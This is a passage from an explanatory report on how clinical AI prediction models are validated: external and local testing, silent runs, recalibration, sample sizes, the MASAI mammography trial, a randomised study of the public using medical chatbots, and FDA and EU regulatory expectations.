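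A low external score may mean that the model is bad or that outcomes are harder to predict in the new patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUC was 0.76 on the data used to develop the models and 0.64 in external tests. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the development and external patients, the external figure rose to 0.68. About a third of the drop was therefore due to the external patients being more alike than the development patients.

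*Rethinking external validation for the target population* covers 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. The researchers held out each hospital in turn and trained a model on the other four to predict death within 30 days. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better.

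In four of the five cases, the score was worse at the held-out hospital than in internal testing. The researchers then reweighted the held-out hospital's patients to resemble those at the training hospitals. At hospitals 1, 3 and 4, the gap then shrank or disappeared, which suggests that differences between patients were the main cause. Much of the gap remained at hospital 5, which treated patients differently from the others. It inserted the valve through an artery in the groin in 56% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals.

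Brier scores are hard to compare across hospitals because they also depend on the death rate. If a model gave every patient the hospital's average risk, its score would be 0.037 at hospital 4, where 3.9% died, and 0.026 at hospital 5, where 2.7% died. Some of the gap at hospitals 3 and 4, which had the highest death rates, may therefore come from those rates rather than from the model. Hospital 5 had the lowest death rate, so this can't explain its poor score, but that score is uncertain because only about 45 patients there died.

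The researchers also measured how unusual each patient was, using a neural network called an autoencoder. It learns to compress and reconstruct the training hospitals' records, and it reconstructs unfamiliar records poorly. Prediction errors were larger for less typical patients. At hospital 4, the errors rose gradually, then sharply among the most unusual tenth of patients. A developer could share the autoencoder with other hospitals without sharing any patient records.

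How much the cause of the gap matters depends on where the model will be used. If the training hospitals plan to use it, the poor score at hospital 4 is not very worrying, because most of their own patients are of the familiar kind and they could withhold predictions for the rare exceptions. If hospital 4 wants to use the model, the unusual patients are its own, and it gets bad predictions for them whatever the cause. Knowing the cause still helps it choose a remedy, such as withholding some predictions, recalibrating or retraining.

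### Running a model silently

A hospital can start local validation with its own past records. But these records don't show whether the model will receive the right data at the right time, so the next step is a silent run. The hospital connects the model to its live systems and records every output without showing any to staff. Later, it compares the outputs with the confirmed diagnoses.

The hospital still needs reliable diagnoses for the patients the model didn't flag. In the earlier delirium example, ward staff missed most of the cases among the 800 unflagged patients, so a sensitivity of 40% looked like 80%. If a trained assessor examines a random 200 of those 800 and finds 30 cases, the hospital can estimate that there are 120 among all 800. Adding the 80 cases the model flagged gives 200 cases, and the correct sensitivity of 80 / 200, or 40%.

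After the silent run, the hospital can set its own threshold. This matters because a threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another, as the sepsis results showed. The hospital sorts the sick patients by score and sets the threshold just low enough to catch the share it wants. To catch 90% of 200 sick patients, for example, it includes the top 180. Then it counts how many healthy patients are also above the threshold and decides whether staff could handle that many alerts.

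If doctors will see the risk itself, the hospital may also need to recalibrate it. A common method adjusts the odds of disease with two numbers, which the hospital estimates from its own patients:

new odds = A × (old odds)^b

The number A raises or lowers every risk, and b makes the risks more or less extreme. For the COVID-19 mortality model above, b, called the calibration slope, averaged 0.50. With b = 0.5 and A = 1, a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3), and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. If fewer patients die than expected from these new risks, A must be below 1. With A = 0.5, the two risks become 60% and 14%.

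As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the AUC, so it can't fix a model that ranks patients badly. A hospital with such a model has to retrain it or choose another one. A hospital that uses only alerts, and sets the threshold by the share of cases it catches, doesn't need to recalibrate, because the same patients would be above the threshold either way.

Youssef and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent run. They cite a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, which researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. After any such change, the hospital needs new patients for the final test. If it sets a threshold to catch 90% of the sick patients in the silent run, the sensitivity on those patients will automatically be 90%. The hospital can tune the model on the first part of the silent run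 and test it on the rest.

Youssef and colleagues also say that local validation can assess clinical usefulness, but a silent run can't, because staff never respond to the alerts.

### How many patients and how often

In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg concludes from simulations that a reliable test needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. He calls a test on ten patients, three of whom have the outcome, "window-dressing". Van Calster and colleagues cite a similar rule of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of the two groups. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) advise against such rules and explain how to calculate the sample size needed for each model and setting. With 100 sick patients, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which may be precise enough for only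 some purposes.

The time it takes to collect 100 cases depends on how common the condition is. A hospital that takes 40 chest X-rays a day, 10% of which show fluid around the lungs, would have 100 cases in 25 days. Hospital 5 in the Dutch study treated 1,672 patients in 11 years, and 2.7% of them died within 30 days. At that rate, it would need about 24 years to record 100 deaths.

Youssef and colleagues don't say how often to repeat a local test, but experience with older models gives some idea. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and the actual rate was 4.1%. In 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. Its overestimate grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, but its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.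 Repeated tests that measured only the AUC would have missed this growing error.

An annual check would probably catch drift this slow. A new scanner, a software update or a change in how doctors define a disease can affect a model overnight, so the model needs a new test straight after any of these. Testing very often doesn't help much, because each test then includes fewer patients. Even with 200 sick patients in each of two tests, a drop in sensitivity of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. Between tests, a hospital can track figures that don't require diagnoses, such as the number of alerts, the average predicted risk and the share of unusual patients. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to test early.

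Repeated tests also become harder to interpret once staff see the alerts and act on them, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Small hospitals

Small hospitals may need local testing most. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* calls prospective validation in rural hospitals the most important part of its framework, because models built in cities or specialist centres may work less well in isolated places. But small hospitals collect cases slowly and have few specialists to confirm diagnoses.

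Youssef and colleagues don't estimate the cost of their proposal, but a rough calculation shows the labour involved. Suppose a hospital takes 20 chest X-rays a day and 5% show the condition. It would need 2,000 X-rays, or 100 days, to find 100 cases. At two minutes per image, rereading them would take one radiologist about 67 hours, or a panel of three a combined 200 hours. The hospital would have to do this again for every repeat test and every model.

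The hospital can save time by rereading only the images the model flagged and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the model flags 300 images, including 90 of the 100 cases. Rereading these and 400 of the other 1,700 takes about 23 hours. The PPV estimate is as precise as if every image had been reread, because the radiologist still checks all the flagged ones. But the sample will probably contain only two or three of the ten missed cases, so the estimate of sensitivity will be rough.

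Several small hospitals could instead validate the model together. They should still report their results separately, since pooling hospitals with different prevalences can inflate the AUC. A small hospital can also rely on larger external studies for evidence about ranking and use its own few cases to check the threshold and the average predicted risk. This is a reasonable compromise because, according to Van Calster and colleagues, calibration usually varies more than the AUC between places and over time. Even a few dozen cases would reveal a model that predicts an average risk of 20% where only 5% of patients are sick.

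### Matching the test to the question

| Test | Data needed | Question it answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | Labelled cases from the original source | How well does the model do on more patients like these? | Performance anywhere else |
| Scrambled-data estimate | Labelled cases from the original source | How much could a network gain from clues such as overall brightness? | Performance at any particular hospital |
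| Leave-one-site-out validation | Labelled cases from several hospitals | How much do results vary when the method moves to a new hospital? | Performance of the final model at the next hospital |
| Calibrated confidence | Labelled original cases and unlabelled images from the new hospital | Roughly how accurate is the model here, if only the imaging has changed? | Sensitivity and PPV, except very roughly |
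| External validation | Labelled cases from another source | How well did the unchanged model do there, at that time? | Performance at other hospitals and later |
| External validation with matched patients | Labelled external cases and a way to compare them with the training patients | Did the score drop because the patients were different? | The effect of differences that nobody recorded |
| Silent run | Current local patients with confirmed diagnoses | How well does the model do here now, and which threshold suits this hospital? | Whether the alerts help patients |
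| Recurring local validation | New local cases for each test | Does the model still work here? | Whether the alerts help patients |

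## Prospective trials and what regulators ask for

A silent run does not show whether a model's alerts help patients. Once staff see the alerts, a patient benefits only if the alert gives someone new information, that person acts on it, and the action works.

Suppose 100 patients on a ward will deteriorate, and a model flags 80 of them. If doctors have already noticed 50 of the 80, as happened with many of the sepsis alerts at Michigan, they learn something new from only 30 alerts. If staff respond to 20 of those, and earlier treatment prevents serious harm in one patient in five, the model helps four people. A model that flagged 80 patients nobody had noticed could help up to 16. Both models have a sensitivity of 80%, so a test of accuracy would not show this difference.

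Doctors may also give a model too little weight. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than both. In another study it cites, doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and the model alone did best.

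Trusting the software too much can also do harm. A radiologist who finds 95 of 100 fractures unaided may find fewer after starting to rely on software that finds 90. The American Hospital Association's *Study Finds New Commercial AI Devices Often Lack Key Performance Data* (2021) quotes a warning that clinicians may be using a tool meant for decision support to make the primary diagnosis. Requiring a human check doesn't fully solve the problem. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, points out in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray doesn't show the hospital how often reviewers catch serious errors.

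A randomised trial measures all of this at once, because it compares outcomes for everyone treated with the tool and everyone treated without it.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also used the software to help find suspicious areas.

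The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
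| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not much worse than the old one. The limit, set in advance, was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the software passed narrowly because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.20.

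ecancer and AusDoc both reported the result as a 12% reduction in cancers after screening. But the interval includes anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and chance could easily explain a difference of this size (p = 0.41). The firmer finding is that the rate did not rise by 20% or more, even though radiologists had 44% less screen reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

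Sensitivity rose because screening found 29% more cancers. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, against 262 and 93 in the other group. Screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed before the next round. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at that round, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help separate these explanations, but a reduction in deaths would take much longer to show.

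The trial tested the complete process on women attending routine screening, which no held-out test can do. Its results are good evidence for other programmes with double reading, similar patients and the same software. They are weaker evidence for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save.

The rule also depends on a threshold, so if another clinic's mammography machines lowered every score slightly, fewer women would score 10 and some high-risk women would no longer get a second reader. A clinic could check for this with a silent run before adopting the Swedish rule.

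### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study of the gap between a model's score on its own and the score of people using it. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

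The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
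|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

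Accuracy fell at two points. Many participants left out important symptoms, so the models named a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations rather than in 95%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message was incomplete. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

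The first of these losses is a distribution shift. The models did well on full descriptions by doctors but had to work with whatever people typed. In MASAI the software received mammograms, as it would in an accuracy test.

Tests without human participants didn't predict the problem. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenarios. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

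Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the study is strong evidence that these chatbots made people worse at naming conditions. It is weaker evidence about people who are actually ill, since the participants were imagining the symptoms and earned £2.25 each. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions. The models date from 2024 and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem, since the models named a relevant condition almost every time they had the full description. Only another test with real people can show whether newer chatbots get better information from their users. The results also don't carry over directly to doctors, who know which symptoms matter.

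### How many cleared devices have had a trial

Trials like these are rare among AI tools on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 of them (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

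The researchers searched in three steps:

1. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
2. They used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summary of each device.
3. They searched PubMed for papers that gave those registration numbers.

This method misses a lot, including unregistered studies and manufacturers' private ones. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't read some summaries in full. A summary normally describes the evidence at the time of clearance, so it won't include trials that start later.

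MASAI appears to be missing from the audit's table, even though the FDA has cleared the software it used, Transpara, and the audit's introduction cites an early paper from the trial. The table lists no single-country trials from outside the United States. The audit also counts only main outcomes, which leaves out any trial that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is therefore probably higher than three.

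Medical Xpress (2024) reports on another review, which covered 521 authorised devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared up to 2023, and *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers a single specialty.

| Source | Devices | With prospective evidence | With a randomised trial |
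|---|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | 130 | At most 4 (3%) | Not given |
| Medical Xpress | 521 | 148 (28%) | 22 (4%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 53 (8%) | 6 (1%) |
| *FDA-Cleared Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* | About 70 | 8.6% | Not given |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 34 (2.5%) | Not given |

The share of devices with prospective evidence ranges from 2.5% to 28%, depending mainly on where the reviewers looked and what they counted. The 2.5% is best read as a minimum. All five reviews agree that most devices reached the market without prospective evidence, and randomised trials are rare in both reviews that counted them. Only Abulibdeh and colleagues give a figure for patient outcomes. Even if they found only a tenth of the devices that had a trial measuring those outcomes, the true share would be about 2%.

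Some of these devices may not need a trial. Software that outlines an organ or removes noise from a scan is unlikely to have a measurable effect on deaths. The researchers did not record how much each device does on its own.

### What the FDA asks for

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, including 668 of the 691 devices above. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which doesn't require a prospective trial and sometimes doesn't require any test on patient data. In the orthopaedic review, 22.8% of devices had no reported clinical testing.

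In January 2025, the FDA set out stricter expectations in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The agency asks manufacturers to explain why their test data provide a robust external validation, and says the data should generally come from sites that did not supply development data. A random held-out set from the same hospitals as the development data would therefore not normally be enough.

The draft's reason is the risk of shortcuts, as in the X-ray experiments. One of the FDA's examples is a ruler that appears in the photographs of melanomas. The agency also asks for:

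- test data that represent the intended patients, equipment and conditions of use
- a description of how the manufacturer kept the test data away from developers
- confidence intervals for every performance estimate
- separate results for different patient groups, sites and equipment
- results at each threshold the user can choose.

Manufacturers may use an existing database if they justify it, so archived images from other hospitals could meet these expectations. The draft therefore addresses unrepresentative test data but doesn't ensure that anyone has checked whether patients benefit.

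The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and would not be even if finalized. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe in advance its planned updates to a model and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new application each time. The manufacturer needs to keep collecting new test cases to avoid reusing one test set for every update.

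The FDA's draft also recommends a plan for tracking a device's performance once it is in use, according to MedTech Dive. Recalls are one reason for such tracking. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had contracted it to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but gave no timetable. Such monitoring is much closer to the recurring local validation described earlier than to a single test before sale. There are no results yet.

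### European law and the research guidelines

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval before sale. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to take account of the geographical and functional setting where the system is meant to be used. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must state in the instructions.

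Neither article says that test data must come from a different hospital. A held-out set from the development source could therefore be enough if that source represents the intended setting, as it might for a tool built and used in one hospital network. For a product sold across Europe, data from one hospital would be hard to defend. As adopted, the Act applies these rules to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

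Two further documents guide researchers but have no legal force. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what to report about a prediction model. Researchers who tested a model only on held-out data can follow it completely if they describe where the data came from and whom the model is for. A paper that follows it is clear and complete, but the model can still be unsuitable for a hospital.

Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge studies of prediction models. They assess risk of bias separately from applicability, meaning how well the study's patients, measurements and outcomes match the reviewer's question. A careful internal test on held-out data from 5,000 patients at a specialist cancer centre could have a low risk of bias and still raise serious concerns about applicability for a reviewer interested in general practice.

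### Matching the evidence to the tool

Kolbinger and Kather argue in *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) that technical metrics often fail to predict a tool's clinical impact. They propose a framework of study designs for tools with different validation needs.

Risk is an obvious basis for deciding what each tool needs. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating each device separately on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, who have an interest in avoiding costly trials, but the idea is reasonable.

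Software that outlines a kidney for a radiologist who checks every outline would score low on both scales, and an external accuracy test may be enough. A chatbot that tells someone with a severe headache to stay at home scores high on both, and the Oxford results suggest that testing it without real users would be close to useless. The Swedish software justified a large trial because it removes the second reader from most mammograms, so a missed cancer is less likely to be caught.

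The FDA's existing risk classes are too broad to make these distinctions, since all 691 devices in the review above were in class II. The risk also depends on how people use a tool. If doctors start using a decision aid to make the primary diagnosis, they are relying on it more than its manufacturer intended, and the original evidence may no longer be enough.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a more uniform standard. Every device would need a test on varied past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial with at least 2,000 people and patient-centred outcomes after clearance. They acknowledge that the version tested in a trial can be out of date by the time the trial ends.

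But no single minimum size suits every tool. A trial with 2,000 people has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%, a drop that might be realistic for an alert about very sick patients. At MASAI's rates, a screening trial of that size would have about three or four interval cancers in total, far too few to compare the groups.
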